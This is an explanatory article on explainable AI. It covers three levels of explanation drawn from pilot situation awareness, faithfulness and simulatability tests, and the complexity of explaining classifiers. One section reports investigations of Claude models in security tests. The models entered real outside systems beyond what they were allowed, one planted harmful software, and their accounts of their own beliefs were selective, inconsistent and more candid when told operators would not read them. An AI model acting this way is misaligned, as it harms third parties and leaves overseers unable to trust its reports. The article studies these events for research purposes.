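# Why it is harder to explain an AI system's reasons and future behaviour than to report what it did

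## What are the three levels of explanation, and what must each deliver?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who use and supervise them. An explanation may be a sentence, a marked-up image, a list of weighted factors, or a forecast of a robot's next moves. The question it answers matters more here than its form. A person may want to know what the system did, why it did it, or what it will do next and would do if circumstances changed.

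These questions differ in difficulty. A log of inputs and outputs often shows what a system did. To explain why, someone has to connect the output to whatever produced it, and to predict what the system will do, they have to account for cases that have not happened yet. The division into three comes from research on airline pilots, who faced the same questions when computers took over part of the flying.

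### From the cockpit to AI

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports on a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then a highly automated aircraft. The pilots were mostly enthusiastic, but they had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. According to *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, Wiener's cockpit observations from those years also showed that pilots repeatedly wanted to know what the automation was doing now, why, how they had got into this state, and what it would do next.

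Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, heard much the same from the crews they studied. They use the term "automation surprise" for when the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Crews usually noticed the misunderstanding when the aircraft flew incorrectly, for instance by passing through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. By then there might be little time left to recover. The risk was greatest when the automation acted without having just been instructed to, the crew had gaps in their understanding of how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about its present and future activity.

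The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, show how one missing fact can block a prediction. Several automatic systems on that aircraft can move the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that sets the pitch of the nose. If the autopilot wrongly drives the nose down, the pilot can pull back on the control column, and a switch at its base stops the stabiliser motor. A newer system called MCAS disables that switch while it is active, so the same pull stops the movement when the autopilot is in command but not when MCAS is. The designer knows which system is in command and can predict the outcome. Barshi and colleagues conclude that a pilot who does not know this cannot say what the system is doing or what it will do next. The crew of the first aircraft to crash did not know that MCAS existed.

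These pilots lacked what human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, the most widely used, has three levels. A person perceives the relevant elements of the surroundings, then comprehends what they mean, and then projects "their status in the near future". An air traffic controller, for example, sees the positions and headings of two aircraft (perception), understands that they are converging at the same altitude (comprehension), and foresees that they will be too close in two minutes (projection). According to the US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), to oversee an AI system people also need this kind of awareness of it, including its current and projected performance.

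Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT turned Endsley's levels into a framework for explanations. They published a preliminary version in 2020 and an extended one in 2022, *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*. They start from what a person needs to know to do a job. A pilot's situation awareness also includes the weather and the other people in the cockpit, but XAI can supply only the part that concerns the AI system. They define three levels within that part.

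A perception-level explanation (level 1) reports what the system did or is doing and what decisions it made. It answers "what" questions by describing the system's inputs and outputs, such as an image it received, the label it assigned, or a route it planned.

A comprehension-level explanation (level 2) explains why the system acted as it did in a particular case. It covers what caused the action and what the action means in terms of the system's goals. For a classifier, the causes could be the input features that most affected the result. For a robot, they could be the goals, costs, rewards or constraints behind a move. Sanneman and Shah draw on Tim Miller's review of social science research on explanation, which observes that people who ask why usually have an alternative in mind, which Miller calls a foil. "Why did it turn left?" tends to mean "why left and not right?", so a good answer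 depends on guessing the foil correctly.

A projection-level explanation (level 3) covers what the system will do next, what it would do in a similar situation, or what it would take to get a different outcome. It answers "what if" and "how" questions. These include cases of the system continuing what it is already doing, changes to the input, and changes to the system itself, such as a new constraint or a different weighting of its objectives.

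### The levels in terms of inputs and outputs

Some notation makes the difference between the levels more exact. Mathematically, many AI systems are functions, which take an input *x* and return an output *f(x)*. For a system that classifies rocks from photographs, *x* is the grid of numbers that makes up the photograph and *f(x)* is the name of a rock type. A neural network computes *f* in layers. The first layer turns the photograph into a new list of numbers, the next layer turns that list into another, and so on until the last layer produces the label. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations.

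Anyone with a copy of the network can read every activation, but the numbers have no labels to show what they represent. Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, describe such systems as combinations of hundreds of non-linear functions, "powerful but incomprehensible". They also note that some explanation methods treat the system as a black box, sending it inputs and recording its outputs without examining its internal workings.

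In this notation, a perception-level explanation is the pair *x* and *f(x)*, or the part of it that someone needs. A comprehension-level explanation gives the reason *f(x)* was *y* and not the foil *y\**, by pointing to parts of *x*, steps in the computation, or the objective the system pursues. A projection-level explanation must cover inputs other than *x*. A counterfactual input, *x′*, is a changed version of *x* that someone uses to ask how the output would differ, such as the same photograph with the light coming from the other side.

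Sanneman and Shah distinguish two kinds of prediction at level 3. Forward simulation means working out the output for a changed input *x′* or a changed system *f′*. In their example, a user wants to add a constraint to a robot's planning problem and needs to know what the new plan would look like. Backward reasoning means starting from a desired output *y′* and finding the inputs for which *f(x′) = y′*. Their example is a user who wants to know what ranges of input would lead a neural network to a particular classification.

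Forward simulation is easy when someone has a copy of the system and a single, fully specified *x′*, because they can run the system on *x′* and read off the result. A supervisor often has neither the copy nor the exact input. The next input may depend on terrain nobody has seen yet, and the supervisor wants an understanding of the system that carries over to cases nobody thought to test. Backward reasoning has a further complication, because many different inputs may give the same output and only some of them are changes a person could bring about.

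### The planetary rover

Sanneman and Shah illustrate the levels with an imaginary rover searching for water on another planet. Water is more likely to be found near certain kinds of rock, which the rover identifies with a camera and an image classifier. The rover follows a learned policy, which is a rule acquired through training that picks an action in each situation. Driving and scientific work both take time, some rocks bring a higher reward than others, some ground is impassable, and the battery limits all the rover's activities. An engineer on the ground monitors the rover's health while a scientist follows the research, and either may ask for new actions during the mission.

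| Level | The engineer and the battery | The scientist and a rock |
|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | What is the current battery level? | Which image went in, and which rock type came out? |
| 2, comprehension | How much power does the rover need to reach the next location? | Which features, such as colour, contributed to the classification, and how sensitive is it to light? |
| 3, projection | Is there enough battery to get there and also perform the science task? | What would the classification be under different lighting? |

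The engineer's questions come from a test of users' awareness that the two researchers propose. Suppose the battery holds 50 units of energy, the drive takes 30 and the science task takes 25. The level 1 answer is 50. The level 2 answer is 30, so the engineer can interpret the battery reading as enough to reach the site. But the drive and the task together need 55, so the level 3 answer is no. An engineer who had only the first two answers could send the rover to a site where it couldn't do its work.

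Backward reasoning looks for changes that would turn that "no" into a "yes". With these numbers, either a route that uses at most 25 units or a task that uses at most 20 would be enough. For forward simulation, suppose the engineer forbids a steep slope, which adds 10 units to the drive, and must predict whether the rover will still head for the same rock by the longer way or pick another. Subtraction is no longer enough, because the answer depends on how the learned policy trades off reward against resource use across every site within reach. The engineer would have to work through the policy, or run it, to find out.

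The example also shows that the border between levels 2 and 3 is not very sharp. "How much power does the rover need to reach the next location?" concerns a future drive and isn't phrased as a "why" question. It still counts as level 2 because the answer provides the constraint that makes the battery reading significant. Plans are also hard to classify. Under the framework, a finished plan produced by a planning program is level 1 information because it is an output, while the plan a robot is currently carrying out is level 3 because it lets an observer foresee the next step. The same list of actions can therefore be level 1 or level 3, depending on what the person uses it for.

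### What makes the upper levels harder

Sanneman and Shah claim that a reason for a single decision does not necessarily let a user predict other decisions. By their definition, a comprehension-level explanation concerns one instance or one foil, and it may reveal only a small part of how the system works. If the engineer learns that the rover went left because the ground on the right was impassable, that is useful, but the engineer still can't predict which way the rover will go when both sides are open.

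The other claim is that people often can't get from level 2 to level 3 on their own. A very skilled engineer or scientist may sometimes be able to infer the prediction from the reasons, given the right calculations, but these are often too complex to do by hand or in the time available, so the system has to supply the prediction. The simple battery question takes one addition and one comparison, while the forbidden slope requires solving the whole planning problem again. Both claims rest on argument and an invented example, so they indicate where to expect difficulty but don't measure it.

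Level 1 can be difficult too. A program that sorts images into a few categories can report its output in one word, but a complex system may take in many factors and produce numerous outputs, of which a given user needs only a handful. Sanneman and Shah name selecting that handful as the main technical challenge at this level. One method they cite, for a program that groups data into clusters, shows the user only some features of the most typical member of each cluster. The selection also depends on the user. The rover's engineer needs the terrain and the battery level, while the scientist needs the photograph of the rock. Cabour and colleagues likewise advise designers to disclose only what is relevant to the task, because too much information overloads people. Still, level 1 only requires choosing among facts the system already has on record, whereas at level 2 somebody has to produce the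 facts first.

If a robot follows a fixed plan, its display can show the next step as easily as the last one, so projection is not always harder. This helps explain why belief-desire-intention agents had come closest to covering all three levels when Sanneman and Shah looked in 2022, though to their knowledge no single system could then address all three on its own. Designers of these agents represent what the agent believes, what it wants and what it intends to do as separate, readable items. The agent can therefore cite a belief to report its input, cite a goal to give a reason, and list the next actions in its sequence. Sanneman and Shah still thought that fully covering levels 2 and 3 would take further techniques, but they did not say this about level 1.

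That finding predates the wide use of chatbots built on large language models. A language model will readily write an answer to any of the three questions, but the answer may not be correct.

### Other ways to draw the lines

The framework had a forerunner in military research. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Chen, Procci and colleagues used Endsley's levels to decide what an interface should show the operator of an autonomous agent such as an unmanned vehicle. The first level covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. The second covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent considers. The third covers the agent's predictions of the consequences and the likelihood of success or failure, along with the uncertainty in those predictions.

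The clearest disagreement is about goals. Chen and colleagues treat a goal as basic information that an operator should see at a glance, alongside the vehicle's position. Sanneman and Shah move it up to level 2 because a goal can explain why the agent is acting as it is. The choice makes little difference for a vehicle whose operator has typed in a destination, since the interface can display the stored goal. It matters more for a system that acquired its behaviour through training. The designers know what they rewarded, but the trained system may not pursue exactly that in every situation, so someone has to infer its effective goal from evidence. Placing the goal at level 2 gives a better idea of the work involved in such a case.

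Sanneman and Shah also widen the third level to include counterfactual cases, so it covers what the agent would do under other conditions as well as what it expects to happen under the present ones. In Endsley's account, each level builds on the one before, so a person projects from what they have comprehended. Chen and colleagues say that an interface need not follow this order. An operator with only seconds to act may need just the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasoning in between. A person can therefore use a prediction without knowing the reasons behind it, much as people use a weather forecast without knowing any meteorology, but they have little information to work with when the prediction is wrong.

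Some specialists would not call a prediction an explanation. The National Academies use "explainability" only for backward-looking information about the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. They put real-time information about what the system is doing, and what it can be expected to do, under "display transparency". The distinction makes sense for military crews, who, the committee believes, will seldom have time to absorb a long explanation during an operation. Sanneman and Shah's broader usage has the advantage of covering both reasons and predictions, so one can ask how far knowing a system's reasons helps a person predict its behaviour.

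### Faithful and plausible explanations

That depends in part on whether the reasons are the real ones. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right to the person who hears it. It can be both, but a plausible explanation isn't necessarily faithful, and people easily accept one that matches their existing theory of what ought to matter.

Suppose the rover's rock classifier labels a rock as a promising type, and the accompanying explanation names the rock's reddish colour. The scientist knows that rocks of this type are reddish and accepts the explanation. But suppose most of the training photographs of such rocks had long shadows in them, and the network responded to the shadows. The explanation is then plausible but unfaithful. The label may even be correct, so nothing looks wrong. The error becomes apparent when the rover photographs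 the same kind of rock at noon, when shadows are short, and the label changes. Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected the label to stay the same.

Mistakes at level 1 are easier to catch because someone can check the reported battery level or label against the log. The rock classifier's log contains the photograph, the label and, if anyone saved them, all the activations, but it doesn't record the reason for the label.

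## How can anyone check that an explanation of why is true?

Anthropic has tried twice to explain why several of its Claude language models broke into real computer systems during tests, first in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) and then in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). The two reports agree on most of what the models did but differ on why they did it.

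The tests were security exercises in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Four models went outside the exercise and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One also put harmful software into a public repository.

Transcripts recorded each of these actions, so investigators could look up what had happened, but finding the right ones took some effort. A first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident, which was discovered in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million and found no other case as severe. After publication it corrected two details, including the number of neighbouring systems a model had entered, which was one rather than several.

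Anthropic's July explanation of why the models acted as they did had much less evidence behind it. The models regularly called the internet a simulation in their chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Anthropic took this at face value and reported that they seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now judged that the models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm.

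Much of the evidence for this concerns a model called Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled these outputs as real in only 1% of its actions. It also acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to one follow-up question, but in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Under further questioning it contradicted itself, so at least one of its answers can't have been an honest report of what it believed.

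This makes the July explanation hard to accept as it stood, but it doesn't establish the September one. Anthropic found no sign in the reasoning text that the model knew it was being misleading, and could not identify a single root cause in the model's training. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's own account, questions that no one can settle by reading logs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

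The models' behaviour in other conditions is even less certain. In a simulated replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for two newer models. But the automated auditor that ran the replica was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use.

Another model had stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When investigators replayed the transcript from that point, for up to ten actions at a time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 50% chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which forecast is closer to the truth, because nobody knows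 what was driving the model.

### One behaviour, several possible causes

If the rover's classifier labels a rock, a geologist can analyse the rock to check the label. Researchers call this kind of known correct answer the ground truth. Nobody has a ground truth for why the classifier chose that label, and the same output may be compatible with several reasons. A model that sincerely believed it was in a simulation could have produced much the same transcript as one that suspected it wasn't but convinced itself that it was, or one that paid little attention to the question.

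Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call this problem underdetermination and illustrate it with an imaginary translation program. Spanish marks the gender of nouns such as "doctor", so the program has to pick one even when the English sentence gives no clue. Suppose a researcher finds a unit in the network that is active whenever the program picks the masculine form, but in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The unit may respond to the profession, which would mean the program assumes that doctors are male, or to maleness, which would mean it has no such bias. To find out which, the researcher needs to test a sentence about a female doctor or a man in another job, because no number of sentences like those in the training data can distinguish the two explanations.

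Lee and colleagues therefore want explanations of a model's workings to meet scientific standards. A claim should be open to refutation, hold up when someone repeats the test, and predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They think many current explanations of neural networks fall short. People can check an explanation against these standards even though they have no ground truth to compare it with.

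### Ratings of plausibility

The simplest check is to ask people whether an explanation makes sense. Researchers either collect ratings or compare the system's explanation with one that a person wrote for the same case, and count a closer match as better. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) criticise both methods in *From Plausible to Actionable*. Ratings depend on who gives them, since medical terminology may impress a layperson even when a doctor would spot a mistake in it. And people often have different but equally reasonable explanations for the same decision, such as whether a post is hate speech, so comparison with a single human-written explanation penalises good explanations that differ from it.

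Better raters and more references would help with these problems, but a rating would still only compare the explanation with the rater's expectations, without examining the system. A false explanation, like the rover's reddish colour, can therefore get a good rating. A true one can get a poor rating because it sounds absurd, for example when a classifier rejects a loan application because of a typing error in the address. Language models make this worse because developers train them to write coherent, helpful text and because the models tend to agree with the user. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

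Fluent wording also seems to add little information about what a system will do. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output, to find the sentence in a passage that most influenced a model's answer to a question. When they put that sentence into a fixed, stiffly worded template, another model's predictions of the first model's answers to further questions improved by 10 to 17 percentage points. When they instead had a language model turn the attribution results into smoother prose, the predictions improved by only about 2 points.

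### Planting a known cause

When there is no independent record of why a model gave an answer, experimenters can supply a cause themselves. In a planted-hint test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that has no bearing on the correct answer, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to B, the cue is the likely reason, and the experimenters check whether the model's explanation mentions it. An explanation that gives only the merits of B is probably incomplete. Miles Turpin and colleagues published an influential version of this test in 2023.

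An advantage of this method is that the experimenter knows at least one true cause. It still needs repeated runs, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model picks B in 20 of 100 runs without the cue and in 60 of 100 with it. The cue then accounts for roughly 40 of the 60, and the other 20 would probably have been B anyway. An explanation that omits the cue may be accurate for those 20 runs, but no one can tell which runs they are.

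A model can also pass such a test by admitting that the cue influenced it while misreporting everything else that did. If it ignores the cue, there is no influence to admit, and the run provides no evidence about its explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is happening more often, as the most capable models increasingly resist such cues. The paper calls this a vanishing signal and notes that in 2025 Anthropic acknowledged, in the documentation for one of its models, that it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

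Anthropic's investigators later used a related method on the incidents. They edited the transcripts to make the internet look more real or less real, then checked whether the model's actions changed.

### Predicting the system with and without its explanation

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict what the system will do. Someone who knows the real reason for a decision should be better at predicting what the system would do in slightly different circumstances. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim discussed this idea in 2017 under the name simulatability. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal separated two versions of the task, as Hong and Roth recount. In the first, an observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In the second, the observer studies an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input.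 Hase and Bansal call only the first forward simulation, while Sanneman and Shah use the term for both.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, formally defines the second version and calls it counterfactual simulatability. A person sees an input *x*, the system's output and its explanation, and forms a mental model *h* of the system. For a counterfactual input *x′*, *h(x′)* is the output the person expects, or ⊥ ("can't tell") if the explanation gives them no basis for an expectation. A good explanation is general, in that it lets the person form expectations about inputs they haven't seen, and precise, in that those expectations match what the system does. A scientist who is told that the rover's classifier labelled a rock by its reddish colour will expect a different label for a grey rock. If the classifier actually responds to shadows, the explanation is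 general but imprecise.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that the explanation helped. If a classifier keeps the same label for 80% of changed photographs, an observer who always predicts "no change" will be right 80% of the time without reading a word. Mayne and colleagues therefore have the observer predict twice:

1. The system receives an input *x*, such as a description of a patient, and gives an answer and an explanation.
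2. The experimenters choose a counterfactual input *x′*, such as a patient who differs only in age.
3. The observer sees *x*, the answer and *x′*, and predicts the system's answer to *x′*.
4. The observer sees all this again together with the explanation, and makes a second prediction.
5. The experimenters run the system on *x′* and score both predictions.

Over many such cases, the difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain:

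gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

An observer who is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the error rate falls from 20% to 14%. This is a drop of 6 points out of 20, so the normalised gain is 30%. A score of 1, or 100%, would mean that the explanations removed every error, and a negative score means that they made the observer less accurate.

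| Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 6 points | 15% |
| 80% | 86% | 6 points | 30% |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | −6 points | −30% |

The third row shows a weakness of the normalised form. With 1,000 cases, a rise from 98% to 99% is only ten predictions, so a little luck can change the score a lot.

### What changes the score

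In practice the observer is usually another language model, because the test needs thousands of predictions. Mayne and colleagues used five such observers to test 18 language models' explanations of their own answers and found normalised gains of 11% to 37%. Those numbers depend on several choices that have little to do with whether the explanations are true.

The choice of counterfactual inputs matters most. If they differ too much from the original input, the observer needs knowledge that no explanation of the original answer would contain. Suppose a model's answer is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. To predict whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the observer must know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill. If the changes are too small, such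 as one feature at a time, they don't show how features work in combination. If a program makes the changes automatically, it may produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after forty.

Mayne and colleagues instead took their counterfactuals from real datasets, using records that differed from the original in at most two features. For one model they also tried records that differed in more features, and the normalised gain fell steadily as the number of differences grew. Scores also varied widely with the subject matter, averaging 43% across all the models on a set of diabetes cases and 6% on a set of moral dilemmas.

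The design of the test may even reverse which kind of explanation ranks higher. Hong and Roth made their counterfactuals by asking a different question about the same passage, and found that a model's step-by-step reasoning helped the observer far more than a short explanation written after the answer. Mayne and colleagues compared similar kinds of text and found that the explanation written for the user helped more. The two teams also used different models and tasks, so the counterfactuals may not fully account for the difference. Neither result supports a general claim that one kind of explanation is more faithful.

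The score also depends on the observer. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weakest of the five observers by 12 points, from 65%, and that of the strongest by 5 points, from 79%. Without an explanation, all five too often predicted that the answer would change when it did not, and seeing the explanation cut this error by between a third and a half. Mayne and colleagues count this as explanations correcting the observer. But an explanation might have the same effect just by making the original answer sound more settled, whatever reasons it gave. Hong and Roth note that it is also an open question how closely a language model's predictions match those of a person who reads the same explanation.

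Random variation between runs lowers the best score that anyone could get. If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question in 70% of runs, even an observer who knows this can be right only 70% of the time. To estimate the effect, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score an observer would get by always predicting each model's most common answer to each question. This gave a maximum normalised gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' measured scores were almost equal, at 36% and 35%, but Qwen achieved 46% of its maximum and Gemma only 38%.

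Even this corrected ceiling is probably too high. The ideal observer knows the model's usual answer to every question, while a real explanation concerns only one answer. A truthful account of why a model diagnosed heart disease in one patient may not mention a factor that would matter only for another patient. Nobody knows how high the best possible explanation of a single case would score, so we can't treat the whole gap between 36% and 78% as unfaithfulness.

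Small changes in wording are another source of noise. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a language model's answer. If the answer changes between *x* and *x′*, the change may therefore have nothing to do with the feature that the experimenters meant to alter. When Mayne and colleagues rephrased their instructions for one model in three ways, its scores stayed between 26% and 30%, which suggests that the wording of the instructions added little noise for that model.

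### Prediction and true causes

A more serious objection is that an explanation can help people predict a system without describing what drives it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer but had no access to the first model's workings. The replacements still produced 88% to 95% of the normalised gain in prediction, depending on the model family. Hong and Roth found a similar pattern with step-by-step reasoning. One model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of other models' answers by 18 points on average.

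Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a sensible account of the case, which would help predict any model that judges such cases similarly. The model's own explanation still did better than the substitute in all five families, but only by 2 to 4 points of normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. This difference is better evidence of faithfulness than the full score, because it excludes the benefit that a well-informed outsider's explanation could also provide.

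Whether a test can expose a false explanation depends on which counterfactuals it includes. If the reddish rocks in the test photographs are also the ones with long shadows, "it went by the colour" can predict the classifier's labels perfectly even if the classifier went by the shadows. Exposing the error would take a reddish rock with a short shadow, which realistic data may not contain. Mayne and colleagues object to artificial counterfactuals such as an executive on a very low salary, because no such person appears in the data. Yet that case would show whether a model went by rank or by pay. Realistic inputs keep together the features that normally occur together, so an experimenter who wants to know which of them is the cause has to separate them, at the risk of giving the system an input so odd that its response means little.

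A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false either, because a true account may be too technical for the observer to use, as Herrewijnen and colleagues recognise. Mayne and colleagues defend the measure on the more modest ground that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related cases. On that view, explanations that repeatedly fail to help are suspect, and those that do help still need to pass other tests.

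The measure is also an average over thousands of cases, while an investigator usually has to explain one event. The four incidents at Anthropic comprised seven runs in all. The obvious way to test whether a model attacked because it thought its surroundings were simulated is to put it in real surroundings and see whether it attacks again. Nobody could do that responsibly, so the investigators built replicas. The replicas were themselves simulations, so a model that concluded it was in a simulation would be right.

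## How much computation does a "why" or a "what if" take?

Suppose an engineer has a complete copy of the rover's rock classifier, can read every number in the network, and can run it as often as they like. The engineer can get the label for a photograph in one run, but finding a short, true reason for that label may take a search so long that no computer could finish it.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues analysed this difficulty in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) using complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. They defined four questions about a classifier's decisions and worked out how hard each is to answer for three types of model. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that every feature and output is either 0 or 1.

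### Four questions about a small classifier

Consider a classifier with three features that computes (*x₁* AND *x₂*) OR *x₃*. It outputs 1 if *x₁* and *x₂* are both 1, or if *x₃* is 1. For the input (1,1,0), the output is 1. The four questions are:

1. What is the smallest change that flips the output? Changing *x₁* to 0 gives (0,1,0), for which the output is 0, so one feature is enough. Changing *x₂* would work equally well.
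2. What is the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of features that fixes the output whatever values the others take? The answer is *x₁* and *x₂* together. As long as both are 1, *x₃* makes no difference.
3. Is a given set of features a sufficient reason? The feature *x₁* on its own is not, because the output would be 0 if *x₂* and *x₃* were both 0.
4. If only some features are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give the output 1? These ways of filling in the rest are called completions. With *x₁* fixed at 1 there are four completions, and three of them give 1.

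A sufficient reason explains one decision, so it belongs at level 2. Finding the smallest change requires reasoning backward, so it belongs at level 3. Counting completions also belongs at level 3, because it forecasts the output when part of the input is unknown. Here the forecast is a 75% chance of a 1, if all completions are equally likely.

Barceló and colleagues illustrate "why" and "what if" questions with an imaginary journal that uses a program to reject papers. A sufficient reason for a rejection would be that the paper had more than ten pages and small type, regardless of its other features. A smallest change that would get the paper accepted might be to improve the motivation and delete two formulas.

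The obvious way to find the smallest sufficient reason is to test every set of features against every completion. Each feature is then either fixed at its actual value, free and set to 0, or free and set to 1, so *n* features require 3ⁿ evaluations. That is 27 evaluations for three features, about 3.5 billion for twenty, and a 375-digit number for a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels.

Many of these evaluations repeat the same input. If the engineer stores the outputs, the classifier needs to run only once on each distinct input, or 8 times for three features and about a million times for twenty. But the number of runs still doubles with every feature added.

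### Shortcuts, and where they run out

Some models allow a much faster search. A perceptron multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. The example classifier is equivalent to a perceptron that computes *x₁* + *x₂* + 2*x₃* and has a threshold of 2. For the input (1,1,0), the total is exactly 2.

Instead of searching through every set of features, the engineer can rank the features by how much changing each one would lower the total. To find the smallest change, the engineer changes them in that order until the output flips. To find the smallest sufficient reason, the engineer keeps the top-ranked features and assumes the rest take the values that make the total lowest. Keeping *x₁* and *x₂* guarantees a total of at least 2, while keeping only one of them guarantees at least 1.

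A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the features, in which each feature appears at most once on any path. Decision trees are the most familiar kind. To find the smallest change that would reverse the answer, the engineer works back from the final answers to the first question, noting at each point the fewest changes needed to reach the opposite answer.

Nobody knows of a fast way to answer "why" and "what if" questions that works for every multilayer network. A unit that adds up *n* inputs, subtracts *n* − 1 and replaces any negative result with 0 computes a logical AND when its inputs are 0s and 1s, and equally simple units can compute OR and NOT. A network of these units can therefore encode a difficult logic puzzle, so a fast method for answering these questions about every network would also solve such puzzles.

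### What the complexity classes mean

A problem is in the class P if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Such methods usually stay practical for large problems, but a method that takes 3ⁿ steps does not.

A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, even if finding the evidence takes much longer. "Can changing at most five features flip the output?" is in NP because running the system once checks any proposed change. A problem is in coNP if a "no" answer has such evidence. "Is this set of features a sufficient reason?" is in coNP because one input that has the same values for those features but a different output proves that it isn't.

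The class Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-p") contains questions about whether some choice works in every case, such as whether some set of five features fixes the output whatever values the other features take. The class #P ("sharp-P") contains problems of counting solutions. A problem is complete for its class if it is among the hardest there, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

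| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Multilayer networks are the hardest type, or tied for hardest, in every row. Greater depth probably adds to the difficulty. Barceló and colleagues proved, under a further assumption, that finding the smallest change is harder for a certain kind of network with 36 layers than for the same kind with 6.

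We have to assume that P and NP are different to conclude that the complete problems have no fast solution. If they are the same, then "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable", as the blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) puts it. The question was still publicly open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about unpublished AI results. If P did equal NP, the first three rows of the table would move into P, though exact counting might remain hard.

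### A change can be easier to find than a reason

In the table, the smallest change (level 3) is in an easier class than the smallest sufficient reason (level 2) for both multilayer networks and decision diagrams, so level 3 doesn't always take more computation than level 2. The engineer needs only one run to confirm that a change flips the output. To confirm that a reason is sufficient, they have to rule out every completion that would give a different output, and they may have to do this for many candidate sets.

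For multilayer networks, counting completions is a level 3 question, which complexity theorists believe is harder than finding the smallest sufficient reason. The order depends on the model. Exact counting is also the harder task for a perceptron, whose smallest sufficient reason is easy to find, but the order is reversed for a decision diagram, where counting is easy and finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard. A program can still approximate the count quickly for a perceptron, but under the usual assumptions this is not possible for multilayer networks in general.

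So the amount of computation needed to answer a question depends less on the question's level than on whether one example can settle the answer or the answer has to hold for a vast number of inputs.

### Why not simply run the system?

Each fully specified "what if" takes one run of the system to answer, which makes repeated querying a serious alternative to feature attribution.

A short statement takes a lot of computation to establish when it covers inputs that nobody has specified. For example, a sufficient reason that fixes 5 features out of 20 covers 32,768 different inputs. The scientist can apply it to any of them without running the classifier again, but only because someone has already established that it holds for all of them.

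A supervisor cannot run the system if they lack a copy or the exact input, or if a realistic trial would be too dangerous, as with the Claude models. Some behaviour is also too rare to appear in any feasible number of runs.

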